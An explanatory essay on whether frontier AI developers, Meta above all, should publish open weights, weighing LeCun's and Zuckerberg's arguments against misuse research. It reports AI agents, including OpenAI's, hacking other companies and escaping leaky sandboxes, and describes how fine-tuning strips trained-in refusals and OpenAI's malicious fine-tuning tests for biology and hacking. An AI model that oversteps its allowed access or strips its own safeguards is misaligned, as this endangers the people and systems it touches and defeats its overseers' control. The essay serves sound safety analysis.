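# Should companies pursuing superintelligence release their most capable models as open weights?

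## What do Meta and its rivals open, and what do they keep closed?

A large AI model produces text, code or images by running its input through billions of stored numbers called weights. Few companies can afford the training that sets these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights can run the model and change it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a product or a paid programming interface (an API).

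Several of the companies that train the largest models also say they are building superintelligence. Strictly, the word means AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, but companies use it loosely. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, often uses it to mean a very capable personal assistant. Some of these companies publish model weights, but they disagree over whether they should ever publish the weights of their strongest models. Meta argued publicly for openness for years and now runs both open and closed models.

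### What a download gives, and why "open source" is a disputed name

A company that hosts a closed model can filter requests, monitor traffic and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can't do this with copies that other people run on their own machines, as anyone with the weights can. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, at a small part of the original cost. Fine-tuning may make the model better at reading contracts, but it may also stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Developers who publish weights usually welcome fine-tuning. When Meta opened a large model in October 2026, its engineers announced ready-made fine-tuning tools the same day, in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

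Companies often call such downloads "open source", but many software developers object to the term for two reasons. First, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has a definition for AI that requires enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releasing weights alone does not meet that requirement, as IntuitionLabs notes in a guide to model licences. Second, open-source software licences let anyone use the code for any purpose, whereas many model licences do not. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) set the company's own terms for using, copying and modifying that model, and the licence for its successor, Llama 4, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The term "open-weight" avoids both objections because it describes only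 what a person can download.

### From the 2024 letter to the 2025 note

Meta launched its Llama family of open-weight models in February 2023. It defended releasing weights openly most fully in July 2024, when Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", alongside the Llama model that was then Meta's strongest. He argued that customers want to train models on their own data, keep that data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta also did not want to build its own products on a platform that a competitor controlled, he wrote, and publishing weights cost it little revenue because selling access to models was not its business. He also argued that openness would spread power more widely and make AI safer.

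Seven months later Meta (2025) set out when it would hold a model back, in its *Frontier AI Framework*. The document covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta's staff described threat scenarios, such as the fully automated break-in of a well-defended corporate network, and asked how much uplift a model would give, meaning how much more an attacker could do with it than with the other means at hand. The answer placed the model at one of three levels:

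- Moderate: the model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Meta may release it.
- High: the model gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta does not release it, limits access to a core research team and works to bring the risk down to moderate.
- Critical: the model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Development stops.

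Meta wrote in the same document that it intended to keep releasing models openly. It also conceded that evaluation science could not yet give definitive numbers for uplift, so the framework committed Meta to a procedure for assessing models but left the final judgement about which were too risky to release to senior managers.

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which Zuckerberg published on 30 July 2025, was less of a reversal than its most quoted phrase suggests. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world as broadly as possible, but warned of "novel safety concerns" and said that Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". In the next sentence, he wrote that a free society requires Meta to aim to empower people as much as possible. He was qualifying an argument for wide distribution, and he did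 not specify a threshold or a model to which the caution would apply.

Still, Meta's view of how people would share in AI had changed since 2024, when the letter presented published weights as the means. In the note, people would share in AI through assistants that know them well and devices such as smart glasses. Meta would deliver these to billions of people through its own products, which a company can do with a closed model.

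### A closed Muse Spark and a revised framework

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. At first, only invited partners could use the API. Meta had built the lab around Alexandr Wang after investing $14.3 billion in his company, Scale AI. Wang described the model as a first step and said that Meta had "plans to open-source future versions". In its report on his statement, crypto.news also quoted a Gartner analyst, Arun Chandrasekaran, who called this a "major shift". Intelligibberish's *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story* was harsher, contrasting the closed model with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, which had called open source "the world's best shot" at getting prosperity and security from AI.

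Meta published a summary of its safety testing on the same day. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company tested Muse Spark for chemical, biological and cyber risks before and after adding protections, and found strong safeguards in every category it measured. It also concluded that the model lacked the autonomy to pose a risk of escaping control. These findings don't show that Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish. But the protections Meta credited included product guardrails and automated monitoring of live traffic, which don't come with downloaded weights, so the good results for the hosted system don't show how the weights alone would have performed.

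Meta revised its framework at the same time. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changed the instruction for models at the high risk level from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 version also directed staff to bring high-risk models down to moderate. The new version makes explicit that the level describes a model before safeguards. Meta may then deploy a high-risk model once it has added safeguards and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

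Meta now lists open release as one of several kinds of deployment, alongside closed release and various limited trials, and the safeguards it requires depend on which kind it chooses. It also commits to promptly updating a model's safety report when the model goes from closed to open. Under these rules, Meta could decide that a model is safe enough to sell through an API but that releasing its weights would be too risky.

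Another revision bears on the recurring dispute over whether to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. Under its 2025 framework, Meta counted an outcome as catastrophic only if nobody could bring it about with "existing tools and resources". Read plainly, those tools included other companies' AI models, so each dangerous model a rival published would have shortened the list of outcomes Meta counted as catastrophic. The 2026 version compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI, which closes the loophole, at least in this part of the test. The 2026 version also adds loss of human control over AI systems as a third area of risk.

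### Glimmer, Wonder and Muse Spark Open

In August 2026 Meta resumed publishing weights, starting with a small model called Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight), and Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use. The licence resolves the objection about permission, but not the one about training data. Wang said at the time that an open version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow.

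In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published with the release, Zuckerberg argued for spreading superintelligence widely rather than leaving it to a few institutions, with a balance of power as the foundation of safety. The means of access he listed were free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power, both of which Meta would run as services. The essay's statement that "everyone must have the ability to use superintelligence" is therefore a promise about use, not a promise to release weights.

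On 2 September, Meta released a better closed model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). On 12 October, it released the Muse Wonder series, which it called its most capable yet (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code, while the stronger Muse Wonder Full is for Muse Code subscribers. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) placed the two models behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks, and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google.

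Three days after Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights it had promised, announcing them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, but only 42 billion are active for any one token, a small unit of text. This design reduces the computation needed to run the model, and Meta showed the whole model working on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that, in Meta's own table, the model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, against 31.1 for Inkling, an American open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab.

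Before the release, Meta gave the model further safety training so that it would resist misuse without the guardrails of Meta's own services. The company reported that the model met its framework's thresholds for release and published results in a model card, a short technical description that accompanies the download. The full evaluation report was not yet out on release day. In the card, Meta also sensibly recommends that anyone deploying the model add guardrails suited to the purpose, but malicious users will ignore this advice. The extra training seems to have reduced the model's ability only slightly. Lambert thinks Meta probably started from Muse Spark 1.2, in which case the model lost one point on a widely used index of model ability. Some observers had suspected that the training broke the model, because Muse Spark Open scored below Muse Spark 1.3, but Lambert considers this much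 less likely.

Meta's open model trails Muse Spark 1.3, but PyTorch states that the two share a base model, the product of the first and most expensive stage of training. A capable outside team could in principle close part of the gap by training the open weights further. Nobody outside Meta has the weights of Muse Wonder, which is built on a larger and stronger base model. Meta reports that this base is why Muse Wonder handles unfamiliar tasks better.

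Meta's practice changed between 2024 and 2026, although no single document announced the change. In July 2024, anyone could download Meta's strongest model. The model available for download in October 2026 was one that Meta had offered commercially about two months earlier and had since surpassed twice.

### The Muse licence

Muse Spark Open has a new license, the Muse Model License, which is stricter than Glimmer's. Developers can adapt the model and build it into their own software for free, but their products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the license forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. Lambert says the conditions also cover derivatives and the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether companies can safely train other models on those outputs. He thinks the forbidden uses alone mean the model shouldn't be called "open source".

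Riley and Lambert report different revenue limits. According to Riley, a company selling hosted access to the model needs its own deal with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million in a 12-month period. Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month across the whole business, which is twelve times as high. A hosting company with revenue of $50 million a year would need a deal under Riley's account but not under Lambert's. On either account, the clause is aimed at large firms that resell access and does not cover individuals or small developers.

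Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant breaches, so the licence mainly serves a commercial purpose. Its ban on military use may restrain companies with legal departments, but it does not physically prevent any use of the files.

### Why Meta stops short of its best model

Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but still wants to offer good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He also expects open models to dominate the industry eventually, and wants their development to stay centred in the United States.

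Outsiders tend to explain Meta's choices about openness in commercial terms. When Glimmer came out, Fortune (2026) observed that Llama had given Meta influence over other developers while rivals earned more by selling access. On this reading, Meta closed its models in April to compete for that revenue. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* similarly attributes the partial return to openness in August to the surging cost of running AI and business customers' desire for control over the models they used. Changes in Meta's own position support the commercial explanation. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access was not Meta's business, but by October 2026 Meta had an API, a subscription coding product and a licence clause covering companies that might undercut these products.

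The two accounts are compatible, and the releases so far fit both. A company worried about misuse would publish an older model whose behaviour it had already observed in use, and a company protecting its sales would publish the same model at about the same time. A published finding that Muse Wonder is safe behind Meta's guardrails but too dangerous without them could distinguish the two motives, as could a decision to keep a model closed long after it had stopped earning money. Neither is on record, and Wang's phrase "security and performance" covers both motives.

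### Practice at other companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed, but OpenAI and Google have opened others. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google has long published a family of smaller models called Gemma. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 2.5, also in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. All of these were less capable than the best models their companies were selling at the time, and the same is true of Muse Spark Open.

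The leading Chinese laboratories open more than Meta does. Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have published the weights of models that beat Muse Spark Open at coding. The French company Mistral had not yet released the weights of Large 4 when it announced the model in October 2026. The table shows what each company opened and kept closed as of mid-October 2026, based mostly on Lambert's survey of the field.

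| Company | Model at or near the company's best | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full (12 October 2026) | No; the weaker Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Not yet on 17 October |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) | Yes |
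| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.3 (18 August 2026) | Yes |

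## What is the case for opening even the strongest models?

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their best models closed. Yann LeCun would like open models to overtake them. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs. He made his case in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

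### LeCun on culture and democracy

LeCun's main argument is about who controls information. It has four premises:

- People will get most of their information through AI assistants, which will be with them all day in devices such as smart glasses.
- Every AI system is biased.
- If the assistants are proprietary, a handful of companies in the United States and China will control them.
- Most countries cannot build a leading model of their own, but they could adapt an open one to their own languages and values.

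LeCun concludes that only open platforms can protect cultural diversity and democracy. He says people need a variety of AI assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers.

These premises support releasing good open models, but not obviously the strongest ones. A government that wants an assistant to answer questions about local history and politics could adapt a model a year behind the best. LeCun extends the case to the strongest models by adding that "people will just use the best system that's around". If he is right, few people will use open models that lag behind, and the companies with the best closed models will shape what everyone reads. But his premise seems too strong. Zuckerberg also thinks people want the most advanced model, "or most advanced at a given cost", and for everyday questions a cheaper model may be good enough.

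LeCun is helping to build an open model instead of waiting for companies to release their best ones. He failed to persuade Meta's leadership to back a collaborative open model, so after leaving Meta he started Project Tapestry with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI. Partners train one shared model, each using its own data and, if it has them, its own computers. They exchange only parameters, so the data stays with its owner. This method is called federated learning (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Anyone could then fine-tune the resulting model.

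LeCun believes that such a collaboration could outperform proprietary systems, but it has not done so yet. When an interviewer at the VivaTech fair in Paris asked when Tapestry would happen, he pointed to existing national models from Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In the UN speech, he had said that the models individual countries build are good but not great. If Tapestry succeeded, the world's strongest model would be open from the start, and it would still be unclear whether that is safe.

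LeCun also expects customers to choose open AI for the same reasons they chose open platforms for websites, which they found cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally. He points to the late 1990s, when anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, cheap standard hardware running open-source software such as Linux had replaced them.

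Even if this prediction about the market comes true, it gives no company a reason to publish its best model now, and it has no bearing on whether doing so would be safe. The economics also differ from those of Linux, which programmers could build piece by piece. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone has to pay for that training and then give the model away.

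### Are the dangers overstated?

LeCun thinks that people in industry and academia greatly overstate the dangers of AI. He compares restricting access to AI with restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and calls such restriction "medieval obscurantism". The analogy depends on his claim at VivaTech that language models spread knowledge but don't generate it. If he is right, a model adds little to what a determined criminal could already read, and restricting it mostly hurts everyone else.

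Advocates of open release can point to at least one false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was then OpenAI's vice-president of research. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of the full model's output at 6.91 out of ten, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size that OpenAI had already released. This is good evidence that developers can misjudge a danger. But the models of 2026 can do far more than GPT-2 could, so it is weak evidence about them.

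Unlike a book, a current model can also act. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says such incidents are entirely preventable and blames poor oversight and leaky sandboxes (the isolated environments in which developers confine agents). He may be right about the cause, but that is a reason not to open such models, because everyone who downloads the weights can choose whether to use a sandbox. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun also said, in Seoul in October, that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This reassurance has the same weakness, because anyone with the weights can reverse that fine-tuning.

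LeCun directs much of this argument against a ban on open models, which he accuses Amodei of wanting. Anthropic insists that it never sought one, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). The printing-press analogy fits a ban better than it fits a company that releases its older models as open weights and keeps only its newest one closed.

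### The forecast behind LeCun's confidence

LeCun's view of the dangers rests partly on his forecast that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He thinks they mostly store and repeat knowledge and cope badly with the physical world. In the UN speech he made exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he said models can "invent new things a little bit". In both fields a computer can check whether a new program or theorem is correct. LeCun thinks AI systems can improve themselves in these fields, but hardly anywhere else.

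"A little bit" was out of date within months. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in September and solutions to hundreds of other open problems in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most prestigious problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

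These results fall within the two fields that LeCun exempted, so they don't refute his claim that language models are limited elsewhere. But they show that he greatly underestimated what models could invent within those fields. People disagree about what the results imply. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and denies that general intelligence has arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, expects the methods to carry over to anything people can definitively test, including making AI better at building AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

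LeCun's exception for coding matters more for open weights than his exception for mathematics. Cyberattacks are largely a matter of software, and a computer can often check whether an attack worked, much as it can check a proof. Even if LeCun is right that language models will never run a household robot, publishing one that is excellent at breaking into networks could still be dangerous.

LeCun expects machines to match humans in every domain eventually, but in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that people will still be "their boss". He hopes to achieve this with a different design, objective-driven AI, in which a system plans its actions to meet a goal and designers build in guardrails. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wants systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He doesn't think fine-tuning achieves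 this for language models. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared AI's level of risk in another talk to that of aircraft, which engineers and regulators have made safe.

In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun argues that secrecy slows research, though he accepts that safety or geopolitics could be a reason to publish less. He doesn't say whether a company should publish the weights of a human-level system. Built-in guardrails wouldn't settle that question, because someone with the weights and code might be able to remove them or change the system's goal. LeCun's case for opening language models therefore doesn't extend to superintelligence without some reason to think the guardrails would stay in place.

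### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence is dangerous in the hands of one company or government and much safer in everyone's. He reasons that people's values conflict, so no single system could be benevolent to everyone, and that people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check as long as none becomes too powerful. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. In an interview reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks others raise.

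If this argument is sound, it applies to the strongest models, because someone whose lawyer is a generation behind would still be at a disadvantage. Zuckerberg even says that the most dangerous scenario for human control of AI is one in which leading labs keep powerful models for themselves.

The argument is less convincing for security than for lawsuits. Defenders have to protect every system because an attacker needs only one weak one. Zuckerberg says society must ensure that defenders always have the advantage. He expects them to have more computing power and sometimes more advanced models, and he wants labs to share unfinished models with the government so that its engineers can repair critical systems early. But defenders cannot have a better model than attackers if everyone has the best one. On biological and chemical weapons, he says labs should change their strategy if harmful examples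 begin to emerge, but they could not recall weights they had already published. In 2024, he said on a podcast that opening models might become unsafe if their capabilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025).

Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power, when the more worrying question is whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg answers that many agents with different owners would check each other. That helps only if the owners can control their own agents. He thinks billions of people would not adopt agents they could not trust, but people can trust a product that later fails them.

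### Would cheap hosted access do the same job?

Even if everyone should be able to use superintelligence, they may not need the weights. Zuckerberg's own plan relies mainly on hosted services. Most people would find these more useful than a download, because they would not need to own or manage special hardware.

The usual argument for opening the strongest models is that people who use a hosted model depend on the host, who can withdraw access, watch what they do and change how the model behaves. Amodei listed the same three powers when he testified to a US Senate committee in July 2023, but he presented them as safety advantages that a developer loses by releasing a model. Both sides therefore agree on what a host can do, but disagree about whether to worry more about hosts abusing their power or users abusing the model.

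Users can lose access to hosted models. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos 5. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that LeCun compared the decision to banning the printing press. No government could have switched off copies that people were already running on their own machines. This is a good reason to want capable open models as a fallback, but a fallback does not have to be the strongest model in the world.

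Zuckerberg also proposes a private mode for personal agents in which even Meta could not see what a user does. This would remove one objection to hosting, but it would make misuse harder for Meta to detect. Hosting therefore loses some of its safety advantage over open weights as the host guarantees more privacy.

Open weights also spread power unevenly, because very large models need costly hardware. LeCun noted at the UN that they take enormous amounts of memory to run, and this was true even of Meta's desktop demonstration of Muse Spark Open. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest models to concentrate misuse among well-resourced actors. That cost presumably concentrates many of the benefits in the same way. Individuals would mostly have to use such a model through a hosting company,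 but they could choose between hosts, and no single host could withdraw the model from everyone.

### What outside researchers can do with the weights

Through an ordinary interface, researchers can send a model requests and study its answers. With the weights, they can also examine its internal computations, fine-tune it without the developer's permission and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model later. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work is impossible without this access. Fine-tuning is especially important for safety testing. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), anyone assessing the worst case for an open model has to consider what it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

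Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that removing harmful examples from a model's training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than adding defences after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. To make this comparison, researchers have to try to retrain the model, which they can't do just by chatting with it. But they also need control over the original training data, which a company doesn't provide when it publishes only the weights.

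Research on older or smaller models can answer many questions, but some behaviours may appear only in the most capable ones, so the research argument partly applies to the strongest models. However, a company can let outside researchers work with the weights without publishing them. This is a form of structured access, in which the developer keeps the model and gives different users different degrees of access. Bengio and colleagues mention giving auditors full access before release. But the company chooses who gets access, and it may leave out its harshest critics. The research argument is a strong reason to give more outsiders access to the strongest models, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists research among the benefits of open weights, and favours a balance of open and proprietary models.

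Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of releasing a model's weights may outweigh the additional risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate, but they say this only of models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite the statement without that restriction, in a framework specifically about open models at or near the frontier, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

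## What can go wrong once the weights are out?

A company that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but a release can't be undone once others have downloaded the weights. If Meta decides next year that Muse Wonder is safe to publish, outside developers will have waited some months for it. If it comes to regret publishing Muse Spark Open, it can delete the files from its own site, but not the copies other people hold. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI), treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk, although Zhipu publishes its own leading models.

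Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer loses a host's powers over each downloaded copy of a model, although it keeps weaker versions of some of those powers.

| What a host can do | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Monitor requests and trace abuse to an account | Companies that host the model can watch their own customers, but nobody can watch a copy on a private machine. |
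| Block dangerous requests | Refusals trained into the model last until someone removes them. Filters around the model work only if whoever runs it installs them. |
| Patch a flaw for every user at once | The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies keep working. |

People can misuse hosted models too. Users can sometimes get forbidden answers by wording requests cleverly, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through the developer's fine-tuning service. But a host that notices the abuse can close the account and fix the weakness.

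### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Critics of open release worry about misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Publishing weights clearly makes misuse harder to prevent, but its effect on loss of control is less clear.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, is mainly concerned with control. Replying to Zuckerberg's August essay, he noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wants governments to bring about a pause in the development of advanced AI, so his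 objection applies to the closed Muse Wonder as much as to Muse Spark Open.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But open release could make it worse in at least one way, because a developer can shut down a misbehaving model everywhere only while it hosts every copy.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, take the dangers of AI much more seriously than he does. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Hinton was one of its senior advisers. The report classes cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a kind of malfunction. The powers that Amodei listed for the Senate are mainly defences against misuse. The report recommends no particular policy and states that it does not necessarily represent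 the chair's views, so it would be wrong to cite it as Bengio's or Hinton's verdict on open weights.

Open weights can also cause harm that nobody intends. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safety training. A hospital or bank that adapts a model may therefore make it less safe without knowing it. If many products rely on the same few open models, they will share those models' flaws, and the original developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Labels that identify AI-generated text and images also become unreliable, because people who run a model themselves can switch the labels off.

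### Why trained-in safeguards come off

Developers usually add refusals late in training by rewarding the model for declining dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place, so cheap fine-tuning can undo the refusals. Toh and Jain cite one team that removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 in computing, and another that did something similar with only about a hundred examples.

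Developers have improved their safety training since Llama 2 came out in 2023. However, OpenAI used its latest safety methods on its open-weight model gpt-oss, and its own researchers still removed the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its scores on general tests.

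Someone has to do this work only once, and can then share the altered model with people who could not have made it. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the released model is weak evidence about the safety of its derivatives, some of which would have failed the same test.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous malicious fine-tuning could make it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. They then fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best in-house training techniques.

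They made one version as capable as possible in biology by training it on specialist data and teaching it to search the web. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it.

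The biology training greatly raised the model's scores on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the estimated human expert score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Compared with o3, it scored one point higher on a test of practical know-how and lower on the other in-house tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on these tests, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

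The hacking results were weaker. Extra training improved the model's score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four of them easy. Without hints, no model completed an attack on any of them.

OpenAI compared these results with a threshold it calls High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology, chemistry or hacking, even after the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. They did not give the rival open models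 the same extra training, so they may have overstated the difference.

The study is a good model because it tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into, rather than how well the released version refused harmful requests. The researchers acknowledge its limits: their training data was fairly small, they gave the models only simple tools, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. They also warn against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

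We can also learn little from this result about releasing a company's strongest model. In July 2025, a month before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as High capability in biology. OpenAI found gpt-oss acceptable to release partly because it was less capable than ChatGPT Agent.

### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

If safety training only hides a model's dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. Before training, the developer uses software to find and remove hazardous content, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens, from the training documents. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes more data and training than getting it to reveal knowledge it already has.

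In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies this paper as the source of the tenfold advantage over later defences that Bengio and colleagues cite. Another approach, unlearning, tries to erase knowledge a model already has. The best tamper-resistant versions have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small update to the weights.

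OpenAI's experience suggests that filtering has to be thorough. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found the two about equally good at biology. This doesn't contradict O'Brien's result, because a model can learn plenty from half of a large dataset. But a developer can't assume that some filtering makes a model much safer.

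Even when documents have been thoroughly filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker who has them can give them to the model, or connect it to a search engine. In OpenAI's test, most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Filtering therefore helps most when the missing information is also hard to find elsewhere.

It is also much less suited to preventing hacking. Detailed knowledge of pathogens is a small part of what most users want from a model, but the skills needed to break into a network overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair software. When OpenAI's hacking version of gpt-oss failed, the cause was usually a weakness in general skills, such as managing its time and using its tools. Developers are trying hard to improve those skills for ordinary customers, and removing them would make the model less useful.

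### From test scores to real attackers

A model may score well on biology questions without helping anyone make a weapon, because that also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The most direct way to measure how much a model helps, known as uplift, is a controlled trial. Organisers randomly give some participants a model and others only the usual resources, such as the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists these trials as one of the three main ways to test for misuse, along with automated tests and attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour.

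The results of a trial depend heavily on who takes part. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time. A trial with students could show whether a model helps beginners, but it would be a poor guide to how much the model helps a state laboratory. No responsible organiser would ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so participants have to work on harmless substitutes. With open weights, someone could also fine-tune the model to help make weapons, and a trial of the model as released cannot show how much help the fine-tuned version would give.

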